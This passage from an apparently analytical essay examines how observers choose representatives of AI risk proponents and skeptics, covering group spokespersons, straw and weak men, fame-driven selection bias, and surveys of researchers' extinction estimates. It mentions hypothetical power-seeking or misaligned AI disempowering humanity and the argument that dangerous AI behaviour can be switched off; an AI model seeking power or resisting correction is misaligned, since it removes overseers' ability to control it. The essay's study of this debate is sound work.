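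1. She reasonably intends to convey the proposition by what she says or does.
2. She has the authority to speak on the subject to which the proposition belongs.
3. She speaks by virtue of that authority as the group's representative.

In one of Lackey's examples, the tobacco company Philip Morris hires a spokesperson and tells him that its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. A reporter asks whether smoking causes disease X. Nobody at the company has heard of disease X, but the spokesperson answers that smoking doesn't cause it. According to Lackey, Philip Morris has asserted this even though none of its members has any belief about it. If the spokesperson announces that the company's favorite film is *Citizen Kane*, he fails the second condition, because films are not his subject. If he tells his wife on vacation that the company ignored valid evidence, he fails the third,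 because he is talking to her as her husband.

An authorized spokesperson shows what a group has committed itself to, which may differ from what its members think. The main reason to look at a spokesperson is that the group has to answer for what she says. Lackey distinguishes the bad spokesperson, who has the authority to speak for the group but misstates its view through incompetence or negligence, from the rogue, who lacks that authority or isn't exercising it. A group can disown what a rogue says, but it has to retract a bad spokesperson's blunder because the blunder was the group's own assertion.

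Organizations within each camp have spokespersons in this sense. Amodei can commit Anthropic to a policy on releasing its models, and Andreessen can speak for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he co-founded. Groups have also made coordinated assertions. Bender, Gebru and their two co-authors answered the pause letter in a joint statement, so the four of them made that assertion as a group. The signers of the Statement on AI Risk arguably asserted its one sentence together.

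Neither camp has offices or a membership roll, so nobody can appoint a spokesperson for it. Lackey thinks informal groups can have spokespersons anyway. She imagines protesters who gather outside a dean's office after a university fires a tenured professor. On the first day, one of them, Mary, tells reporters what the group objects to, but she is only giving her opinion of what the others think. The protesters keep meeting, Mary keeps talking to the press, and nobody objects. At some point, Lackey says, Mary acquires the authority to speak for them. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, whose rival account Lackey criticizes, might deny this, because he holds that only genuine organizations can authorize someone to act for them.

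Even on Lackey's more generous view, the AI camps do not seem to have spokespersons. Mary's fellow protesters know that she is speaking for them and have the chance to object. Many proponents have never met Yudkowsky or read him, so their silence doesn't authorize him to speak for them. Others disagree with him openly, as Bengio and Russell did when they signed the pause letter that he thought was too weak. And when he calls for a shutdown of AI training, he is giving his own opinion, so he does not meet the third condition.

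Skeptics are even harder for one person to represent. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* divides the dispute into three positions, which it calls doomers, realists and boosters. Realists and boosters agree that existential risk should not be a big worry now. But realists agree with doomers that AI poses serious risks and that boosters downplay them, and boosters agree with doomers that AI is progressing extremely quickly. Since "skeptics" covers both realists and boosters, a person could speak for all skeptics only on whether existential risk should be a big worry now.

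Journalists and event organizers cannot appoint a spokesperson for either camp. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, put Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on stage against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The organizers chose the speakers, and the camps had no say. On Lackey's account, the audience has no part in deciding who speaks for a group. If a police chief appoints a woman as spokesperson and a sexist town refuses to listen to her, she still speaks for the department. Townsend, in *Group assertion and group silencing*, objects that an audience can silence a group by refusing to treat its statements as they deserve, as happened to an indigenous community that tried to make claims about its natural environment. But even if Townsend is right that a spokesperson needs her audience's recognition, that recognition alone would not make her a group's spokesperson.

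Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, argues that the account cannot distinguish a group's lies from its merely misleading statements, and Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects its division of group assertion into two kinds. Both objections concern groups that make assertions. The AI camps have not yet spoken as groups, so neither has a statement to retract when one of its famous members says something foolish.

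### The weakest advocate

People usually look at a camp's weakest advocates because its opponents have pointed them out. The familiar complaint about this is that the opponents are attacking a straw man, but philosophers now distinguish several ways to make the other side look worse than it is. Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin described a second form of the fallacy in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006). Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, summarizes the difference: a speaker can misrepresent a particular argument, or can misrepresent the state of the whole debate by selecting a weak opponent to answer. Aikin and John Casey later added a third form, in which the speaker makes the opponent up. In the AI dispute the three might look like this:

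- Straw man: Soares wants governments to have the option to stop AI development, and a critic replies that it would be absurd to ban computers. The critic has distorted what Soares said.
- Weak man: a skeptic quotes Yampolskiy's claim that people who doubt evolution are more likely to doubt AI risk, and presents it as the proponents' case. Yampolskiy does make the claim, but even if it were true, it would tell us nothing about the risk, and he has better arguments. A proponent could do the same to skeptics with "let's gamble", an objection on Yampolskiy's own list.
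- Hollow man: a speaker says that "some people" think computers can never hurt anyone, demolishes the idea, and names nobody who holds it.

In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), Aikin and Casey argue that none of these is always a fallacy. Logic textbooks, for example, are full of silly arguments that few sensible people would make, and students learn from them. Presenting a poor argument becomes a fallacy when the speaker uses it to close the discussion too early and to suggest that the other side is not competent enough to deserve a hearing.

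Citing a weak man can do damage even when the speaker admits that the person is unusual. In *Weak Men Are Superweapons*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that people think of a category through its central examples, so a sparrow seems like more of a bird than an ostrich does. Someone who hears often enough about the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets soldiers' funerals, may start to treat it as a central example of religion. Ordinary believers then have to distance themselves from it before they can argue for their own views. Alexander also describes an inoculation effect, in which people who have seen a terrible argument for an idea defeated are more likely to doubt the idea when they later meet a good argument for it. Limiting a complaint to "some" members of a group offers little protection, because the other members reasonably worry that people will apply it to them too.

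Alexander concludes that members of a group will defend people they disagree with, because they expect to succeed or fail together. A proponent who keeps quiet about a colleague's wild prediction may agree with it, or may only be afraid of giving skeptics something to use against her camp. Her silence is therefore a poor basis for judging the camp, at least while opponents are listening.

A good reply to the complaint about weak men is that a poor argument is a fair target if it is widely held or influential. Aikin and Casey partly agree, saying that answering a weak argument sometimes makes a better discussion possible, especially if the argument has many adherents. Alexander points out that people harmed by an unrepresentative minority have a right to complain about it, even though the complaint will unfairly hurt the majority.

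Whether an argument represents a side depends largely on how many people on that side hold it. *What are the limits of the weak man* quotes a scale by Bryan Caplan that starts with criticizing a viewpoint for a foolish position that no adherent holds, then moves to one that some adherents hold. The post argues that attacking the worst arguments is a distraction when the aim is to find out whether a view is true, but may be right when the aim is to study how a group of believers thinks. A comparison of epistemic conduct has the second aim. If most members of a camp rely on a bad argument, an observer who ignores it out of politeness will misjudge the camp.

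The post goes further and suggests that a view deserves suspicion if a few careful people keep having to supply better arguments for a crowd that believes it for bad reasons, because it would be a strange coincidence if the crowd were right. But the post's own example is a counterexample. Many people who accept evolution wrongly believe that individual organisms evolve during their lifetimes. They are still right that evolution is true, and not by coincidence, because they got the conclusion from biologists and misunderstood only the explanation. Skeptics and proponents who repeat a poor argument may likewise have got their conclusion from someone with a better one.

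An observer who calls a poor argument common needs to know how many people on that side accept it, and how many don't. Many proponents consider the claim that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves one of the weakest skeptical arguments, and Field asked his respondents about it. Putting a question like this to a sample of skeptics can show whether it is fair to focus on the argument. Even a long collection of bad social media posts can't show this, because it leaves out the skeptics who don't make the argument.

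### The strongest advocate

Defeating a poor argument for a view doesn't show that the view is false, so a person who wants to know whether AI could cause a catastrophe should look for the best case on each side. Aikin and Casey give several reasons for this kind of charity. Truth is most likely to come out when both sides argue as responsibly and in as much detail as possible, so a person whose opponent falls short may have to construct a better argument for that opponent. Charity also helps people whose views rarely get a hearing. It helps students too, because a teacher can turn a student's clumsy remark about a philosopher into a real objection and so show the student how to improve.

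A good candidate on the proponents' side is Joseph Carlsmith, for his report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", first published in 2021. Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the probabilities to get a risk of about 5 percent by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10 percent. Because he gives a number for each premise, a critic can see exactly which one to dispute. On the skeptics' side, Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" would be a good choice.

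A novice will find it hard to identify the strongest advocate because, as Goldman says, she cannot judge the strength of an argument. She could ask members of each camp to nominate someone, but the best case for a view sometimes comes from someone who doesn't hold it. Katja Grace founded AI Impacts, the group behind the survey that Scher cited. In 2022 she published "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", one of the more careful statements of the skeptical position. Later that year she published an essay arguing that people should take slowing AI down seriously, which puts her with the proponents. "Counterarguments" is therefore good evidence about the skeptics' arguments, but it should be counted as an example of a proponent's conduct.

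Charity can also mislead. In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, Aikin and Casey (2016) use the term "iron man" for replacing an argument with a stronger version, and they argue that this is sometimes as much of a fallacy as a straw man. One example in *Don't Feed The Trolls* is a 2012 television interview with Eric Cantor, a leading Republican in the US House of Representatives. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, asked how his party's refusal ever to raise taxes fitted with Ronald Reagan having raised them, and Cantor denied that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates were much lower when Reagan left office than when he entered it. This argument was better than Cantor's, but Cantor hadn't made it, and it made Stahl look ignorant even though she had her facts right.

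Aikin and Casey offer four rough signs that an iron man is a fallacy:

- the argument is clearly unlikely to be relevant or to succeed even after repairs;
- the repairs would take more time than there is, and other issues are more pressing;
- taking this speaker seriously would encourage more bad arguments;
- the improved version makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man.

The last of these could easily arise in the AI dispute. Barnett and colleagues spend much of their essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AIs trained by present methods will have alien preferences. One commenter thought this claim was beside the point, since even a human who became superintelligent might be disastrous for everyone else, and he wished they had strengthened the argument before refuting it. Another replied that such essays are needed because so many people believe the argument as Yudkowsky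 and Soares make it. Both comments are reasonable, because the stronger version matters more for deciding what to think about AI and the original matters more for assessing Yudkowsky and Soares or the people they have persuaded. If a defender of the book now put forward the stronger version and accused Barnett and colleagues of attacking a straw man, he would be doing to them what the blogger did to Stahl.

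Charity can also distort a judgment of someone's conduct. Suppose a skeptic says on television that people can just pull the plug, and a generous observer takes him to mean that companies and governments will have many chances to notice and correct dangerous behavior while AI systems are still fairly weak. That is a serious argument, and a version of it appears in the essay by Barnett and colleagues. But the observer did the careful reasoning herself, and if she credits the skeptic with it, she mistakes her own good conduct for his. She should interpret his meaning charitably but judge his conduct by what he did.

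### Choosing in one sense and concluding in another

The examples so far show how rarely the five senses lead to the same person:

| Sense | Proponent | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | An Anthropic employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" | A machine-learning researcher who has never written about the risk |
| Influential | Yudkowsky, Hinton or Amodei, depending on the audience | LeCun or Andreessen, depending on the audience |
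| Authorized | Nobody for the camp; Amodei for Anthropic | Nobody for the camp; Andreessen for his firm |
| Weakest | Yampolskiy, judged only by his remark about evolution | Someone who says "let's gamble" |
| Strongest | Carlsmith | Narayanan and Kapoor |

Amodei and Andreessen each appear twice in the table, because running a powerful organization brings influence as well as authority. Other overlaps are possible, but nobody in the table is likely to be both typical and influential, since most members of any large camp have little influence. A different observer could fill some cells differently, and Yampolskiy's place depends on which of his sentences the observer reads.

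All five choices are legitimate, but they invite the same error, which is to choose a person because he represents a side in one sense and then judge the side as if he represented it in another. For example, a critic might pick Yudkowsky because he is influential, find fault with his methods, and conclude that proponents reason badly, as if he were typical. Barnett and colleagues mostly avoid this error. When they compare the book's method to theology, they are talking about Yudkowsky and Soares. A reader who applies the comparison to AI safety researchers in general is the one making the error.

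The error can also make a camp look better than it is. Carlsmith states his probabilities openly, but this doesn't show that proponents usually do. If OpenAI endorses a statement, its employees may still disagree with it. A survey might find that the typical skeptic has never heard of instrumental convergence, but skeptics may still have a good answer to it, because that depends on their strongest advocates. Seawright and Gerring make a similar point about extreme cases. In their data, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were the furthest from the average on democracy. They accept studying such countries as long as the researcher keeps the other countries in view and doesn't treat the extreme ones as representative.

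A comparison can also go wrong if the observer uses a different sense of "represent" for each camp. The two invented camps that Ruth and Anders judged had identical scores, running from 0 to 3. Comparing the best-scoring member of each gives 3 against 3, and comparing the worst gives 0 against 0. But an observer who compares the best-scoring proponent with a skeptic from the middle of the range gets 3 against 2, or 3 against 1, and concludes that proponents behave better. Someone who has read Carlsmith's report and knows skeptics only from Andreessen's manifesto is in much the same position.

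Anyone who gives a verdict on a side should state in which sense the people they judged represent it. For example, anyone with access to a newspaper archive could check the claim that "the three skeptics whom American newspapers quote most often rarely answer objections." The broader claim that "skeptics rarely answer objections" covers thousands of people, most of whom have never appeared in a newspaper.

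## How selecting for prominence distorts the picture of a side

Most people judge AI risk proponents and skeptics by the ones they have heard of. These people may not be typical of their side, because some of the reasons people become famous may bear on how they argue. A researcher who predicts that everyone will die, or who calls the proponents fools, is easier to quote than one who says the evidence is mixed. If fame had nothing to do with how a person argues, a few famous people would be much like a small random sample, and judging a side by them would do little harm.

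### How far the famous differ from the rest

Suppose someone could score the conduct of every member of a camp, and let s be the standard deviation of the scores. Members also differ in whatever earns attention, such as boldness, fluency or good connections. Let r be the correlation between this and conduct. If r is −0.3, members who earn more attention tend to behave somewhat worse, but with plenty of exceptions.

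If both quantities follow a normal distribution, we can work out in three steps how the most visible members behave on average.

1. A member who is z standard deviations above average in what earns attention will differ from the camp's average conduct by r × z × s, on average. If r is −0.3 and z is 2, that is 0.6 s below average.
2. The most visible fraction p of the camp is everyone above some cutoff. Their average z, which we can call L(p), is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by p. For the top 1 percent, the cutoff is 2.33 and the height there is 0.0267, so L is 0.0267 / 0.01, or 2.67.
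3. The most visible members therefore differ from the camp's average conduct by r × s × L(p).

Suppose the members of two camps behave equally well on average and vary equally, but r is −0.3 in camp A and −0.1 in camp B.

| Who the observer looks at | L(p) | Camp A (r = −0.3) | Camp B (r = −0.1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most visible 10 percent | 1.75 | −0.53 s | −0.18 s | 0.35 s |
| Most visible 1 percent | 2.67 | −0.80 s | −0.27 s | 0.53 s |
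| Most visible 0.1 percent | 3.37 | −1.01 s | −0.34 s | 0.67 s |

An observer who compares the most visible 1 percent of each camp will find a gap of about 0.53 s, all of it due to selection. In the example of Ruth and Anders, where scores ran from 0 to 3, s was about 1.1 points, so the gap would be about 0.6 points. If the observer picked one person at random from each of these groups, the one from B would behave better about 65 times in 100.

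If r were −0.3 in both camps, the famous members of each would fall 0.80 s below their own camp's average, and the observer would correctly find no difference. If one camp behaved better by 0.4 s, its famous members would also behave better by 0.4 s. So fame's attraction of careless people distorts a comparison of famous proponents with famous skeptics only if it is stronger in one camp than in the other.

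The bias also doesn't cancel if the observer looks at different fractions of the two camps. Suppose newspapers quote ten people from each camp, but one camp has 1,000 members and the other has 10,000. Those quoted are then the top 1 percent of the smaller camp and the top 0.1 percent of the larger one. Even if r is −0.3 in both, those quoted from the larger camp will look worse by 0.21 s.

Nobody has measured r for AI risk proponents or skeptics, and it is easy to invent reasons why it would favor either side. Perhaps television producers invite proponents for their scientific prizes and skeptics for their put-downs, which would make famous skeptics look worse. Or perhaps the most frightened proponents get the most attention on social media, while skeptics become known through academic papers. The value of r also depends on where the observer looks, and it can be positive. Ruth found her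 proponents in long essays, where care probably helps a writer gain readers.

Real fame is much more unequal than a normal curve allows, but this matters less than it seems to because the selection depends only on how people rank in fame. The formula would give misleading results if fame and conduct were related differently at the very top, for example if only the half-dozen most famous people were careless.

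### Larger camps have worse members

Some observers look for the worst member of a camp instead of the most famous. The larger the camp, the worse that member is likely to be, even if fame has nothing to do with conduct. If conduct scores are normally distributed, the worst of 100 people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 1,000 about 3.2. If two camps of these sizes are otherwise identical, the worst-behaved person overall will belong to the larger one ten times out of eleven. A critic who wants a longer list will find about 23 people more than 2 standard deviations below the mean in the larger camp, but only about two in the smaller one.

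Scott Alexander describes the resulting mistake in "Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers" (2015). He strings together true news stories about cardiologists who committed crimes, then says he has no reason to think cardiologists are worse than anyone else. There are enough of them to supply the stories. He names the fallacy after Alyssa Vance's example of Chinese robbers. China has more than a billion people, so a writer who dislikes the Chinese will never run out of true stories about Chinese robbers, even if robbery is no more common there than elsewhere. The stories reveal little about the group unless the reader also knows the robbery rate.

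The same arithmetic applies to good conduct, because the best of 1,000 people tends to be better than the best of 100. So comparing the strongest advocates tends to favor the larger camp, and comparing the weakest tends to favor the smaller. Which AI camp is larger depends on who counts as a member, as the surveys discussed below show.

### Evidence that attention selects

The best-known evidence linking fame to worse judgment comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over almost two decades and checked them against what happened. The experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock also found that "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, forecast worse than "foxes", who draw on many ideas and qualify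 what they say. Hedgehogs make better television guests because they give short, confident answers.

Since stating uncertainty is one of the markers of good conduct, Tetlock's result is close to direct evidence of a negative r. It doesn't show whether overconfident people become famous or fame makes people overconfident, but in either case a camp's celebrities will look worse than the rest of the camp. A bigger limitation is that Tetlock did not compare the two sides of a single dispute. His result is a reason to expect a negative r among both proponents and skeptics, but it doesn't show which is more negative.

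Social media seems to select for hostility. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden studied 2.7 million posts by American news organizations and members of Congress for *Out-group Animosity Drives Engagement on Social Media* (2021). The odds that people would share a post rose by about 67 percent with each additional word that referred to the other political side. Social media also overrepresents the people who post most. The Pew Research Center reported in 2019 that 10 percent of American adults on Twitter had written 97 percent of all tweets about national politics by American adults. If the AI dispute works the same way, most of what an outsider sees of each camp online is its most talkative members attacking the other side.

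Nobody seems to have repeated Tetlock's test on people who argue about AI risk. There is evidence that the people who come forward hold unusual opinions, although it doesn't directly measure their conduct. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half and Neel Nanda at 10 percent or more. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

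Audiences are also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organizers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience beforehand how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. The average answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The paper lists self-selection among the likely reasons for the gap, along with differences in wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

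### What AI researchers at large say

An observer can't tell how unusual the famous people are without knowing what the others think. Two teams have surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and newspaper readers could easily get opposite impressions from the two teams' results.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the public debate represents researchers' opinions. The team, based at University College London (UCL), identified the researchers who wrote 43,325 AI papers in an online repository and invited a random 99,516 of them to take part in a survey in the summer of 2024. It analyzed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team sorted each answer by hand into up to three categories.

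Only 3.4 percent of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent). The paper concludes that only 3 percent of AI researchers prioritize existential risks. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, makes a stronger claim in the headline of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, where she answers "Our survey suggests not".

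The survey doesn't support that headline, because the question asked for only one worry. The 3.4 percent are the people who named existential risk when asked for their main worry. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will end humanity this century, but is certain that it is already spreading lies, may well answer "misinformation". She would then be among the 97 percent, although she takes the risk of extinction more seriously than most people do. Similarly, only 4 percent named privacy, but that doesn't show that the other 96 percent are unconcerned about it.

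The team also counted four related fears separately from existential risk: alignment and control (4.0 percent), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). One answer under disempowerment predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which many proponents would call an existential risk. Together with existential risk, these four categories add up to 12 percent, although the true total is lower if some answers fell into more than one. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a plague would probably have been counted under malicious use. Karanam writes that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

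But some answers clearly support the UCL team's view that the public debate gives extinction too much prominence. One respondent said they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence but were afraid of what people would do with much simpler AI. About half of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, so many could expect very capable AI and still worry more about something else.

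*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's group, that asked about extinction directly. The 2,778 researchers who answered in October 2023 had all published at one of six leading AI venues. Each received one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent for two versions and 10 percent for the one in which the cause was a human failure to control AI. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

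The same survey shows how much difference it makes to ask for only one worry. Grace and colleagues had some of their respondents rate eleven possible harms separately, and 86 percent said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. More than 30 percent said the same of each of the other harms, including a powerful AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe. In the UCL survey, which asked for only one worry, 8.8 percent named misinformation. For economic inequality, the figures were 71 percent and 3.8 percent. The two surveys reached somewhat different populations, but this can hardly explain tenfold or twentyfold differences, which arise because people have many worries and can put only one first.

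Experts who rate risks one at a time tend to express concern about many of them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing much changes. But their definition of catastrophe was much broader than extinction and included a loss of more than $100 billion.

The newest round of the AI Impacts survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but reports answers from December 2024. For the general question about extinction or disempowerment, Portfolio's Hungarian summary, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives a mean of 18.3 percent and a median of 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Scher's figure of "something like 10 percent" was therefore right for this round. When AI Impacts combined all three versions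 of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

A belief rule with a 10 percent threshold would thus count about half of these researchers as proponents, and a 25 percent threshold would count about a quarter. The UCL figure is no basis for deciding who is a proponent, though it might seem to make proponents a tiny minority.

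### Who answers surveys

Both teams invited far more people than responded, so their samples may have a selection effect of their own. In the newest AI Impacts round, 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited responded, or about 10 percent. If people who are worried about AI are more likely to respond, the survey will overstate how worried researchers are.

We can work out how much this might matter. Let x be the true share of researchers who give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, and suppose that they are k times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their share among the respondents will then be

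kx / (kx + 1 − x)

This share was 51 percent. If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to respond, the share among everyone invited would be 34 percent, and if they were five times as likely, 17 percent. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a chance below 10 percent, the roughly 760 respondents who gave a higher one make up 3.8 percent of everyone invited. So non-response alone cannot bring the AI Impacts figure down to the UCL team's 3.4 percent.

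Grace defends her method in her October 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts, comparing it with that of the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). She says that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4 percent, against 15 percent for her own 2023 survey, and that the UCL team reported no efforts to reduce non-response bias and discarded a fifth of the completed surveys.

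Grace's comparison of response rates is a little unfair. The 4 percent includes only the responses that the UCL team analyzed, while the 15 percent includes everyone who answered any question in her survey. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates are about 5 percent and 14 percent. The UCL team reports a rate of 7.6 percent, but this counts every survey started. Grace's survey still had a clearly higher response rate, although the rate fell in the following round.

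Grace has better evidence than response rates. Her invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, so most recipients couldn't tell it would ask about extinction. She paid respondents, and about 95 percent of those who answered a question reached the end. Most importantly, the median was also 5 percent among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and such people are unlikely to take a survey out of alarm. This is a strong reply to the charge that worried people produced the result. But it also means the 5 percent comes partly from people who have hardly considered the question, so it is better evidence of what researchers are willing to say than of how large the risk is.

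Grace concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, that experts' forecasts are inconsistent, and that she can't tell how many respondents have literal extinction in mind. She also says AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues, which is what the UCL team found.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports further objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them were written from a doomer's perspective. His opinion kept him out of the sample, which is the kind of bias that Grace considers small. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. A comparison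 that drew skeptics from Grace's respondents would therefore include few people like Bender and Gebru. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because these companies now publish less.

Survey answers can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The FAQ discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who first told respondents about some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These respondents gave estimates of the chance of extinction almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that it would be strange for someone who meant one in a million to write 5 percent instead of 0 or 1. This seems reasonable, but anyone who sorts researchers into camps by a percentage should be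 less confident about those near the threshold.

The same people can look like proponents or skeptics, depending on which of their answers an observer reads. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But 55 percent of those asked about people's concerns over future AI risks said these were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

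Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers in a December 2024 survey, apparently the same AI Impacts round, ran from 1 to 25 percent. Yampolskiy, at 99 percent, LeCun, at effectively zero, and Irving all fall outside that range, while Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent falls inside it. So at least some of the best-known people are unusual in what they believe. Neither survey measured how researchers handle objections or correct their errors, so we can't infer that the same people are unusual in how they argue.

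Opinion may also have changed since these answers were collected. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked what speed of progress would make respondents most optimistic, only 35 percent chose a slower one. The questions were different, so this isn't a measured trend, but it is a reason not to assume that answers from 2024 describe the camps in late 2026.

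### How people generalize from a few cases

Business Insider told its readers that its six experts might not represent AI researchers in general, and Palisade says something similar about its interviews. Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett tested how well such warnings work in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980). In one experiment, people watched a videotaped interview with a man they believed was a prison guard. Some saw a humane guard and others saw an inhumane one. The experimenters told some viewers that the guard was typical, others that he was highly unusual, and the rest nothing about how typical he was.

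People who had seen the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general than people who had seen the inhumane one, and warning them that the guard they saw was unusual made little difference. In another experiment, a magazine article about a woman who had spent many years on welfare made readers think worse of welfare recipients, even if they had also read statistics showing that most people leave welfare much sooner.

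Direct replications of these experiments with modern sample sizes are hard to find. The closest support comes from research on journalism. In *The Utility of Exemplars in Persuasive Communications* (1994), Hans-Bernd Brosius and Anke Bathelt had people listen to radio reports that stated what most people thought about an issue and also quoted individuals. The quoted individuals influenced listeners' impressions of public opinion much more than the general statements did. Much the same happens when an article says that researchers are divided and then quotes one very frightened proponent.

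But people don't always generalize so freely. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (1983), Nisbett, David Krantz, Christopher Jepson and Ziva Kunda asked people to imagine exploring an island and finding samples of an unknown chemical element, an unknown bird and an unknown tribe. After learning that one sample of the element burned with a green flame, most people concluded that nearly all of it would. After hearing about one obese member of the tribe, they were much more cautious, and even twenty obese members did not fully convince them. They understood that weight varies more from person to person than an element's properties vary from sample to sample.

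This suggests that people generalize from one case when they think the group is uniform. They may think so more readily about the other side than about their own. In *The Perception of Variability Within In-Groups and Out-Groups*, George Quattrone and Edward Jones (1980) showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of a student making a simple choice, such as which kind of music to listen to. Viewers generalized more from his choice when they believed he attended the other university, at least if they had no strong expectations beforehand. A proponent may therefore see one rude skeptic as typical of skeptics but one rude proponent as a person having a bad day, and a skeptic may do the reverse.

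In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood report that Americans thought 32 percent of Democrats were lesbian, gay or bisexual, when the true figure was about 6 percent, and that 38 percent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2 percent did. The errors were larger when people described the party they opposed. Some of this has nothing to do with politics, because people overestimate small percentages of almost anything, as David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis argued in 2018. But Ahler and Sood asked about the groups that people associate with each party. Outsiders may similarly overestimate how many AI risk proponents write on LessWrong, or how many skeptics are venture capitalists.

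Ahler and Sood also gave some people the correct figures for the party they opposed, and these people then considered its supporters less extreme and felt less distant from them. A specific number may thus help more than a general warning that a case is unusual. Observers of the AI dispute can find such figures for what researchers believe, but not yet for how they argue.

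## Choosing which parts of a person's record to count

After choosing whom to judge, an observer still has to choose which of their statements to consider. A prominent proponent or skeptic has usually made thousands of statements over many years, in papers, interviews and social media posts, and hardly anyone reads them all. So the observer draws a second sample, from one person's record. Even if Ruth and Anders had judged the same proponent, they could have disagreed about him, because she would have read his essays and he would have watched his short clips.

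### Six examples from Yudkowsky's record

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the forecasts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known forum theorist. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended) was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that people new to the subject were taking Yudkowsky's word for it. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel also took the danger seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few percent.

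He gave six examples of what he considered overconfidence:

- Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, by his own guess no later than 2010, and to wipe out humanity by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to build an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon transform the world.
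- In the early 2010s he treated the arguments for AI catastrophe as close to decisive, although Garfinkel thinks they had important gaps.
- In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about advanced AI from a theorem about rational choice. Later critics thought that the theorem implied little about how AI would behave.
- As far as Garfinkel knew, he had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

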